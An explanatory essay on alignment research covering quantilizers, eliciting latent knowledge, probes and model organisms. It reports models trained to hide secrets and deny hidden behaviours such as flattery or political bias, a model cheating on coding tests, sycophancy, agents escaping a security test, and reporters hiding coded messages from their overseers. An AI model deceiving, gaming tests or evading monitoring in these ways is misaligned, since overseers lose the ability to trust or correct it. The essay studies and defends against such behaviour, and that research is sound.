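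The general argument is short. Let D(a) be the probability that an ordinary person takes action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Choosing from the top fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying each side by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary actions

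If the ordinary expected cost is 0.000001 and q is 0.01, the bound is 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001. The trading example gives exactly this value if a crash has a cost of 1.

Under the consistency rule, a breaker can easily refute the claim "this trader will never cause a crash". But they can't refute the claim that its expected cost is at most 0.0001 by pointing to an unlucky choice, because the claim already allows for one, so they have to attack its assumptions. The bound holds whichever actions turn out to be dangerous, so it covers the worst case for what people don't know about the costs and uses probability only for the choice of action. Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee of this kind.

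#### The cost of ordinary actions

The bound is only as reliable as the figure of 0.000001. If the true figure is 0.001, the bound rises to 0.1. To establish the smaller figure by observation with 95% confidence, people would need about three million independent trials in which nothing goes wrong, because N such trials show only that the chance of failure is below about 3/N. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the quantilizer will work.

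#### Hidden benefits

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that no action does unexpected good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. Suppose a clinic scores its doctors by the number of patients they see. On 99% of days, a doctor takes time to talk to patients and does them some good that the score leaves out, a hidden cost of −1. On the other 1%, the doctor rushes and misses something serious, a hidden cost of 99. The average hidden cost of an ordinary day is therefore zero, and so is the simple bound. But the rushed days have the highest scores, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would rush every day, with a hidden cost of 99 each time.

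Carey gives a version of the guarantee that allows for hidden benefits up to some limit b, where k is the average hidden cost of ordinary actions:

performance ≥ expected score − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q

For the clinic, k is 0, b is 1 and q is 0.01, so the guarantee is the expected score minus 99, which matches the example. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate ordinary behaviour exactly. Carey's *When to use quantilization* notes that an AI's actions could in general bring enormous benefit or harm, and treats whether any important task fits Taylor's assumption as a question for experiments.

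#### Many decisions in a row

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose three trades are harmless separately but crash the market together, and an ordinary trader makes each one, independently, 1% of the time. The trader causes a crash with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If each trade makes up the most profitable 1% of the choices at its stage, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes all three every time, and the crash is certain. Each decision stays within its limit of 100 times the ordinary risk, but the limits multiply over the three decisions to allow a million times the ordinary risk.

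The builder could have the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once instead of choosing each step. The original bound would then apply to the plan, though the system would perform worse than one that chose from the best 1% at every step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming the costs are independent. If the costs of three decisions add up, the bound is only 0.0003. The breaker can answer with the three trades, which have a cost only in combination.

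#### Imperfect copies

In practice, nobody has the exact distribution of ordinary actions. A developer has a limited number of examples and trains a network to imitate the best of them. Carey tried this in three simple games, each with a score that left out part of what the designer wanted. In all three, systems trained to maximise the score got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation in only one game, where the player controls a hopping robot. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only game of the three in which the theorem's assumption about hidden benefits held. The theorem's guarantee is about an exact quantilizer, and a trained one may not behave like it.

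Developers of language models already use something similar. A comment on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, points out that training from human feedback usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a base model. This penalty limits the average drift, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Drift is usually measured by KL divergence, the average of log(Q(a)/D(a)) over the actions the new system takes, where Q(a) and D(a) are the probabilities that the new system and the base model take action a. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. Another system with the same divergence could take an action about 38% of the time even if the base model had only a one-in-a-million chance of taking it.

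## Counterexamples built as trained models

Turner wanted researchers to run experiments instead of designing around imagined failures. They can combine the two approaches by training a model that they know has the failure the breaker imagined, then testing whether a proposed method detects it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease.

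The experiment usually goes as follows:

1. Choose a failure story, such as a model that knows the right answer and gives a different one.
2. Train a model to fail in this way.
3. Check that it really does.
4. Apply the method without revealing what the training put in.
5. Compare the result with the truth.

Nobody could take the last step with a real SmartVault, because people can't find out where the diamond is. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions they can answer, such as sums, and withholding the answers from the method.

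Researchers can sometimes build a counterexample by changing the text that an existing model reads, instead of training a new model. They used this method to build a counterexample to a well-known proposal for ELK.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

A reporter trained on people's answers may learn to imitate people, as the human simulator does. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by training without people's answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both. They expected few other features inside a language model to have this property.

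Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write one version that ends with "Yes" and another that ends with "No". They feed both to the model and record its activations, which are the numbers it calculates internally as it reads. From the activations for each "Yes" version they subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No", so that the last word alone doesn't tell the versions apart. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the probe's number for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its number for the "No" version, the loss for the question is

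(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the numbers is close to 0. That probe has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" has a loss of 0 whichever answer is right, because the formula doesn't use the right answer.

A probe that answers every question wrong therefore has the same loss as one that answers every question right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever direction made it more accurate and described how one might choose the direction without labels.

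They tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after correcting for any bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. The probe still found the truth when the model's output was false, as a solution to ELK must, though the evidence came from a single model.

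### "Banana" and "Shed"

Flipping all of a probe's answers doesn't change its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that flipping any selection of them doesn't either, once they had corrected a slight bias towards low numbers in the formula. (Shah, who had worried that he could tell a failure story about any algorithm, was one of the researchers.)

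A simpler theorem of theirs has a short proof. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, but in the example its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

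This refutes the argument that consistency singles out knowledge. It doesn't show that training would produce such a probe, because a probe can use only what it can read from the activations, and training might still favour the truth. Farquhar and colleagues point this out, so they also ran experiments.

Researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added a random word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. The probes classified the reviews well without the added words, but adding them reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" every time.

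Real data rarely contain anything so odd, so the next test used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and then gave her verdict on the review. The researchers had chosen that verdict at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's verdict regardless of the review.

In another test, Alice's opinion was only implicit. The prompt showed her correctly sorting texts by topic, except when the topic was a company. It included the explanation that she always gets these wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given for new texts about companies, but still did well on other topics.

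These cases are strong because the model had the information. A probe trained on the right answers worked well in all the experiments, so the search had picked up something other than the truth. Farquhar and colleagues leave open what that was in the film experiment. The probe it found may have tracked Alice's opinion, or it may only have checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matched the one at the end of the prompt. The counterexample holds either way, since neither is the truth about the review.

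Burns had suggested that a model might have only a few features that resemble truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions won't solve the problem.

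The method's original scores are still valid, but consistency may have contributed little to them. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons, who found that a standard statistical method with no consistency condition had done about 97 to 98% as well in the original tests. The statistical method finds the direction in which the activations of the two versions differ most, which often corresponds to truth on ordinary questions.

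### Attempts to repair the search

A builder can try to remove a feature that is more prominent than truth. Contrast-consistent search already removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". Because the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately. This should help with "Banana" and "Shed", which produce two obvious clusters, but like the clause about broad nails, it works best on the kind of example that prompted it.

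*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a different method, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. As a counterexample to their own method, the researchers imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't depend on the sun.

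In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods on harder data, along with training on easy questions, which was the builder's first proposal for the SmartVault. In one task, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. More prominent distractions reduced accuracy more. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

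Another task used unaltered statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether each statement was accurate, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Canavan and colleagues used a fairly small model for this test, and a larger one might do better. But the result shows that the cause of the "Banana" failure can also operate in text that wasn't written for an experiment.

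Combining many probes sometimes helped, as did combining easy labelled questions with unlabelled hard ones, but neither was reliable. The clustering repair was tested on only some of the data, and the results didn't change the paper's conclusions. The paper's main concern is that people would use these methods without right answers to check against, so a method that had learned the wrong feature could go unnoticed until it caused a disaster.

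### Models taught to make mistakes

Whereas Farquhar and colleagues changed only the prompts, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained the failure into the model itself in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Working with the research group EleutherAI, they trained a separate copy of each of eight language models for each of twelve kinds of question, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but makes a systematic mistake if the name is "Bob". On addition questions with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 69 as the answer to 34 + 25.

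The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This is close to ARC's problem, because the training data are consistent with the probe learning either the true answer or the answer the model is about to give. These are the same when Alice is answering but different when Bob is.

The researchers measured each probe by the chance that it would give a higher score to a random true statement than to a random false one, so that 0.5 means guessing. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it had recovered:

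share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe that has learned the truth from Alice. On hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. With training on all of Alice's questions instead of only the easy ones, the best probe recovered 89%.

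The builder's first idea did fairly well here. Probes on the network's middle layers usually gave the true answer even when the model's output was false, though probes on later layers sometimes matched the output instead. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer by a rule that didn't require any of Bob's questions, so a developer with only trusted data could have followed it.

Contrast-consistent search did worse, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, although its supposed advantage is that it can also learn from hard questions that nobody has labelled.

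They also trained a detector to recognise the model's normal internal activity when it answers Alice's easy questions. The detector could usually distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, scoring 0.95 on the same scale, though its training data included none of Bob's questions.

These results don't resolve the human simulator counterexample, because Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that have little in common with the beliefs of a person fooled by a photograph. The scores also depended somewhat on how the researchers trained the models. For the best kind of probe, the share recovered fell from 76% to 69% when they retrained each whole model instead of a small set of added parameters.

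### Models taught to keep secrets

Bob gives wrong answers but has no particular secret. In 2025, researchers began training models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) started with a model that gives hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. They could recover the word both by prompting the model and by examining its internals.

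Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared three kinds of secret. One group of models played Taboo with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". Another model received an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, in a simple code. It followed the instruction but refused to reveal it. Some of the remaining models had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and others that the user was a man. They gave advice to match but said they didn't know the user's gender. After checking that the models used their secrets, the researchers had a smaller model act as an auditor and try to guess each secret using various tools.

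The most effective tool, also one of the simplest, was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With tools of this kind, the auditor found the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models when they were asked direct questions, apparently because training had strongly suppressed one English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

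Tools that read the model's internals also helped the auditor, but less, especially when the auditor asked the model about the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using its secret, so the secret may not show up in its activations at that moment. ARC's predictor, by contrast, has to take the theft into account to forecast the video. Testing these tools on a model that refuses to answer may therefore make reading a predictor look harder than it is.

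How a model is trained can also make the tools tested on it look more effective than they are. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models on little except material related to the secret. This left traces throughout the activations, and tools that read the Taboo model's internals were unrealistically effective. They fixed the problem by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

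#### A larger collection

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering users, praising the work of researchers at Anthropic (the developer of Claude) while treating everyone else normally, and quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers gave each behaviour to four models, combining two ways of training it in (with examples of the behaviour or with invented documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

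An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could name up to ten suspected behaviours each time. An attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write the openings of many different texts for the tested model to complete. A tool that adjusted the tested model's activations to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the adjusted models reported faults they didn't have.

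The investigator's success rate varied greatly with the training method. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from examples and then had the stronger training against confession. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some failures came from the investigator rather than the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. A tool that read the model's internals found features related to the input and output of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested the suspicion it raised. A breaker has to rule out investigator error before blaming the method.

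The breaker must also check that the failure is really there. Sheshadri and colleagues found that each of their 56 models showed its behaviour more often than the model they started from. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a stricter check, with criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, that may be because the model shows little of the behaviour.

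### Secrets that the researchers did not plant

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses existing models that Chinese developers trained to censor certain political subjects, such as the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, instead of building a new one. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

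The researchers tested two models from the Qwen3 family on 90 questions, using more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model and checked with another one. Truthful answers increased most reliably when the researchers showed the model examples of truthful answers to other questions, trained it to be honest on unrelated subjects, or stopped presenting the question as a conversation. For the last approach, they had the model complete an unfinished document in which a censored assistant avoids the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers.

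The falsehoods were also easy to detect. When asked to judge whether its own answers were true, a censored model did almost as well as an uncensored model.

This evidence is closer to the failures people worry about, because the developers had their own reasons for training the models this way and weren't setting a puzzle for auditors. But the concealment was deliberate, and the researchers already knew the facts. Like Alice, the "Unbiased AI" is a character. Its answers were useful here because the researchers could check them against the facts. On a question nobody could check, they wouldn't know whether the model was reporting its own knowledge or writing what an unbiased AI might say.

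### What a built counterexample proves

A model deliberately trained to have a failure can refute a claim about detection, such as "this method reports what any model knows", but not a claim that a training scheme produces honest models, because the researchers who built the model weren't following that scheme. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their flattering models on 3,000 conversations full of flattery. This shows that a model can flatter people and deny it, but not that developers would ever produce such a model by accident.

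To test a training scheme, researchers have to train a model with it and see how the model behaves. OpenAI did this unintentionally with its GPT-4o update, later withdrawn, when it rewarded approval and produced a model that flattered users. Researchers have also long described hypothetical systems that pursue a high score over their assigned task. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a security test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

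Models trained as counterexamples also don't show how common a failure is. The 58.0% success rate on AuditBench depends on which 14 behaviours the researchers chose, how they trained them in, and which model did the investigating, so it is not the chance that an auditor would catch a hidden behaviour in a commercial model. Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions and kept those on which the model was least accurate, so their results don't measure how often the model says false things about Chinese politics.

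#### "You put it there yourselves"

If a builder claims that a method works on every model, one model on which it fails refutes the claim, even if the breaker put the failure there deliberately. Diogenes also made his example by hand, and it still refuted Plato's definition. The objection that the failure exists only because the breaker put it there succeeds only if the builder's claim is narrower, for example that the method works on models that developers have trained in the usual way. Which claim the builder needs depends on whether the players have agreed that a merely possible case counts.

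A failure built by hand can also be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, whereas a behaviour that develops gradually may be spread more widely. If a method misses even the planted failure, the counterexample is therefore stronger. But a built failure can also be artificially hard to find. Nearly every tool failed on the Taboo models because training had suppressed a particular word, and few dangerous secrets depend on one word.

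The breaker should therefore explain why the method failed and whether the same cause is likely to occur elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues used absurd words, "Banana" and "Shed", but they could explain that the method failed because it finds whatever is most prominent. Canavan and colleagues later saw the same failure with the political leaning of real statements. Nobody has yet explained as clearly why investigators fail on the hardest AuditBench models, so it is harder to say what those failures imply about other models.

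*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, gives two reasons for building misaligned models. First, researchers can practise on them, because they have designed the misalignment to be measurable. Second, the models can provide evidence that the hard problems are real, which may persuade other people to invest in solving them. A planted failure suits the first purpose well. For the second, how the failure arose matters much more, and sceptics can reasonably ask to see it develop under the kind of training that companies use.

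The essay also warns that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to recognise once seen, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning or misbehaved openly. Model organisms have a similar limitation, since their builders can plant only failures they know how to describe and measure, whereas ARC worries about a model that uses facts people don't know in ways they can't describe.

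## What it shows when no counterexample is found

If a builder claims that a definition never admits a bad system, one valid counterexample refutes the claim, but a thousand correctly sorted cases don't prove it. Tests with planted failures have the same limit, because a method may catch every planted failure and still miss one that nobody thought to plant. A failed search can only raise confidence, and how much depends on how likely the searchers were to find a flaw if there was one.

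### What a failed search is worth

Suppose that one in ten proposed definitions is sound, and that a breaker who examines a flawed one has a 40% chance of missing the flaw. Out of 100 definitions, all 10 sound ones and 36 of the 90 flawed ones would survive the search. A surviving definition therefore has a 10 in 46 chance of being sound, or about 22%.

More generally, if s is the chance that a definition is sound before anyone searches, m is the chance that a searcher misses a flaw, and n searchers work independently, then after they all fail

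confidence = s / (s + (1 − s) × mⁿ)

With three independent searchers, confidence rises to about 63%. But if all three think alike, the second and third miss whatever the first missed, and confidence stays at 22%.

Real searchers are somewhere in between. Suppose that 30% of flawed definitions have a flaw that none of the searchers could see, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same few papers, and that each searcher independently finds six out of seven of the other flaws. Each still misses 40% overall, but extra searchers now add very little:

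| Failed searches | Independent searchers | 30% shared blind spot | Identical searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 41% | 26% | 22% |
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 22% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 27% | 22% |

With this blind spot, confidence cannot exceed about 27%, however many people search. It could reach 95% only if the shared blind spot covered less than 0.6% of flawed definitions. A builder whose scheme has survived ten machine-learning researchers might therefore learn more from someone in another field, such as a locksmith, than from an eleventh researcher.

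These figures are correct only if judges never accept a bad counterexample. If judges would wrongly reject a sound definition 20% of the time, a reported counterexample lowers the chance that the definition is sound from 10% to about 4%, not to zero. Shah's all-purpose failure story is the extreme case because it applies equally to sound and flawed schemes, so hearing it should not change anyone's confidence in a scheme.

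The 40% is invented, and the real figure would be hard to measure for definitions of alignment. Examples from neighbouring subjects suggest that good researchers miss a lot. Two years after Halpern and Pearl published their definition of causation, Pearl helped to find a case that it arguably got wrong. The first theorem about prover-estimator debate contained a mistake that its authors missed.

### No known failure and no failure

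Christiano's stated aim is an algorithm for which he can't tell any plausible story of failure. Christiano and colleagues similarly want a scheme for which they can't think of a counterexample "despite trying hard". Whether a scheme meets these standards depends partly on who is searching, although whether a counterexample exists does not. A scheme could meet them and later stop meeting them without changing, because somebody thought of a new way for it to fail.

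Christiano doesn't expect to prove that a scheme is safe. At best, he thinks, theorists will have persuasive arguments and will have searched for a failure story for several years without success. He expects experiments to keep revealing unforeseen failures, or places where reality doesn't quite match the theory. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the ELK report, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, described a similar end point, in which the breaker keeps adding complications and the builder keeps adapting until, after many rounds, it is very hard to think of anything that breaks the scheme.

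A long series of rounds can be weaker evidence than it seems. If the builder repairs the scheme after each counterexample, the final version handles all the old cases because the builder designed it to. Those cases provide little evidence about flaws that the latest repair introduced, so the searches since that repair matter most.

### The ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered in *Prizes for ELK proposals* to pay $5,000 to $50,000 to anyone who, playing the builder, proposed a training scheme that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A scheme could win without solving ELK if the breaker had to say something new about the test case to defeat it. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

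ARC judged the entries in two batches. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first contained 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. Nobody won $50,000, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

ARC grouped about 90% of the entries into families and described a counterexample to each family. It gave prizes to proposals that it could break only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and mostly gave honourable mentions to promising proposals that a simpler counterexample broke.

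#### A reporter that helps another AI

The most popular idea among the winners was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. Unlike the human simulator's answers, the direct translator's answers contain information about the vault that isn't in the video. The designers could therefore train a second AI to use the reporter's answers in some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when the second AI did well.

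The breaker's first reply is that the reporter could hide a code in its answers. "The diamond is safe" and "Yes, it's safe" mean the same to the owner, but could stand for 0 and 1. The reporter could also encode messages in its answers to questions that people can't answer. With twenty such yes-or-no questions, it could send any one of about a million messages, whatever the true answers are. ARC thinks codes like these are essentially always available, so a proposal that such codes defeated earned only an honourable mention.

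The better entries allowed only a few possible answers to each question and required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC could find a counterexample to these only by assuming that the reporter could hide its code in its choice of a whole imaginary world that fits the video. For example, the reporter could give any answer about the dark side of the moon, because nothing in the vault depends on it. The designers could exclude irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible there are always relevant facts that the video doesn't settle, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter would choose its answers about those facts to suit the code. ARC can imagine cases where a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation, but it isn't sure that one could in general, so it counted these entries as worth a prize.

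#### Small changes in the world

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each later one. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer sees nothing odd. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator reports a theft in the ninth and a safe diamond in the tenth. The designers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

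ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores what it knows as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state, but it may change the meaning from a full vault to an empty one. The direct translator's answers would then jump more than the human simulator's, and the penalty would fall on the wrong reporter. ARC considered asking for a predictor with a smoother internal state, but neither ARC nor the entrants found a version of the idea that avoided the problem.

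#### Other families

The other families included these:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | The reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and picks any world that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that would help another model predict people | The reporter is a human simulator so scrambled that no other model can make use of its workings |
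| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's values | Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer values than working out what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The best compression simulates a person and keeps only what that person would believe |
| Change one answer, rerun the predictor, and ask people whether the other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the change and simulates a person reasoning about it |
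| Train reporters for a series of stronger and stronger predictors, changing the reporter slightly each time | One predictor starts to model the world in a second way, and the reporter adds a human simulator for that part |
| Let the predictor pass work to a model that reasons as people do | The reporter describes an imaginary world with a computer in the corner that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs |
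| Train on more and more careful human judges | The reporter imitates a judge slightly better than the best one in the training data, who can still be fooled |

ARC admits that some of these replies are shaky. It isn't clear, for example, that any reporter could do the computation needed for the best compression, and ARC expects that in practice a good compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. The breaker still wins under the worst-case standard. But someone deciding which scheme to try first can learn from how much the breaker had to assume, which the result of the round doesn't record.

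#### How far the entrants repeated one another

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but found that most of them explored approaches it had also considered. It says it "underestimated how much convergence there would be" among them. Its list of winners by family has 29 entries, 16 of which proposed some version of the reporter that helps another AI.

The estimated chance that the next proposal will succeed changes by about a factor of ten depending on how the contest's attempts are counted. After n failures and no successes, a rough rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next attempt will succeed at 1/(n + 2). If the contest was 197 separate attempts, the chance is about 0.5%. If each family counts as one attempt, there were only about 16, and the chance is about 6%. Neither figure is very reliable, because proposals aren't random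 draws from a fixed pool.

Some of the overlap came from people reading each other's ideas. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, a prizewinner estimated that an earlier comment by Scott Viteri had doubled their chance of having their idea. They suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the prize, an equal split of the half that depended on both of them. Sharing ideas this way is good for research, but it makes the searches less independent.

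The breakers were less varied than the builders. Some entrants sent in counterexamples that were new to ARC, but ARC decided which ones defeated which proposals. ARC acknowledges making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. If a proposal had survived, people would have learned mainly that one small group with a shared way of thinking couldn't break it.

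### What ARC expected and what followed

People in the contest also looked for a scheme without a counterexample and didn't find one, which is some evidence that no such scheme exists. The strength of this evidence again depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. Many of them were newcomers working for a short time. One person, whose proposals would have earned $15,000 if they had been eligible for a prize, estimated that the work had taken 20 to 30 hours.

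In 2021, before the ELK report came out, Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for avoiding egregious misalignment that appears to work even in the worst case. He said his estimate would have been much lower ten years earlier. He thought problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often end with either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. If his search failed, he hoped at least to identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, which he called "a really great consolation prize".

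In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that they would make "significant progress" by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to a solution or by better understanding why the problem is difficult. After the contest, when ARC had spent about nine months on ELK, one of its researchers wrote that they had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick but had found no fundamental obstacle. The same researcher put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at about a third.

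This estimate of a third and Christiano's earlier range are about different problems, so the difference between them doesn't measure what ARC learned. But by the formula for failed searches, someone who drops from 50% to a third after a failed search must think the search had an even chance of finding a solution if one existed. That seems a lot to expect of nine months' work on a problem that ARC considers central to alignment. Someone who put that chance at 10% should have moved only from 50% to about 47%.

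Others were less optimistic from the start. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement understood MIRI to be quite sceptical about solving ELK in the worst case. According to the commenter, MIRI was instead trying to encourage AI systems whose thinking resembles people's, so that problems like ELK would be easier to solve in practice.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved on to a more basic question, how to formalise the presumption of independence. It released a paper on this problem, which it described as open and central to its approach to ELK at the time. The presumption is the everyday habit of treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. If a vault's camera fails on 1% of nights and a thief comes on 1% of nights, a reasonable first estimate is that both happen on one night in 10,000. Once someone points out that thieves break cameras, the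 estimate should rise. Arguments of this kind are called heuristic arguments, and unlike proofs, they can be overturned by later arguments. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture grew out of the same interest in explanations that fall short of proof.

A reviewer looking back at the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s announcement wrote that, as far as they knew, ELK was still an open problem. They valued the episode partly because it gave people a better idea of how quickly such research progresses. ARC's forecast for 2022 was probably too optimistic, although "significant progress" is vague enough to defend. The game produced a long list of broken schemes, most of them broken by a version of the human simulator. Christiano had hoped to combine such failure stories into a single account of why no scheme could work. That would require a test case that defeats every possible scheme, which is much harder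 to establish than one that defeats every scheme suggested so far.

### AI systems as breakers

Developers can now use AI systems to run many searches for counterexamples at little cost. This helps most where a computer can check the result. If an AI proposes an attack on an encryption scheme, people can run the attack and see whether it recovers the message. If it proposes a small circuit as an example of ARC's property P, a program can test the circuit on every input.

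Someone still has to judge whether failure stories written in words are valid, and a large supply of them can make judging harder. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 stories about a scheme, of which 1% are valid, and a judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and 5% of the others. The judge will accept 90 valid stories and 495 invalid ones, so only about 15% of the accepted stories are real counterexamples. The judge's standards may also drift over that many stories, as ARC's did over fewer than 200 proposals.

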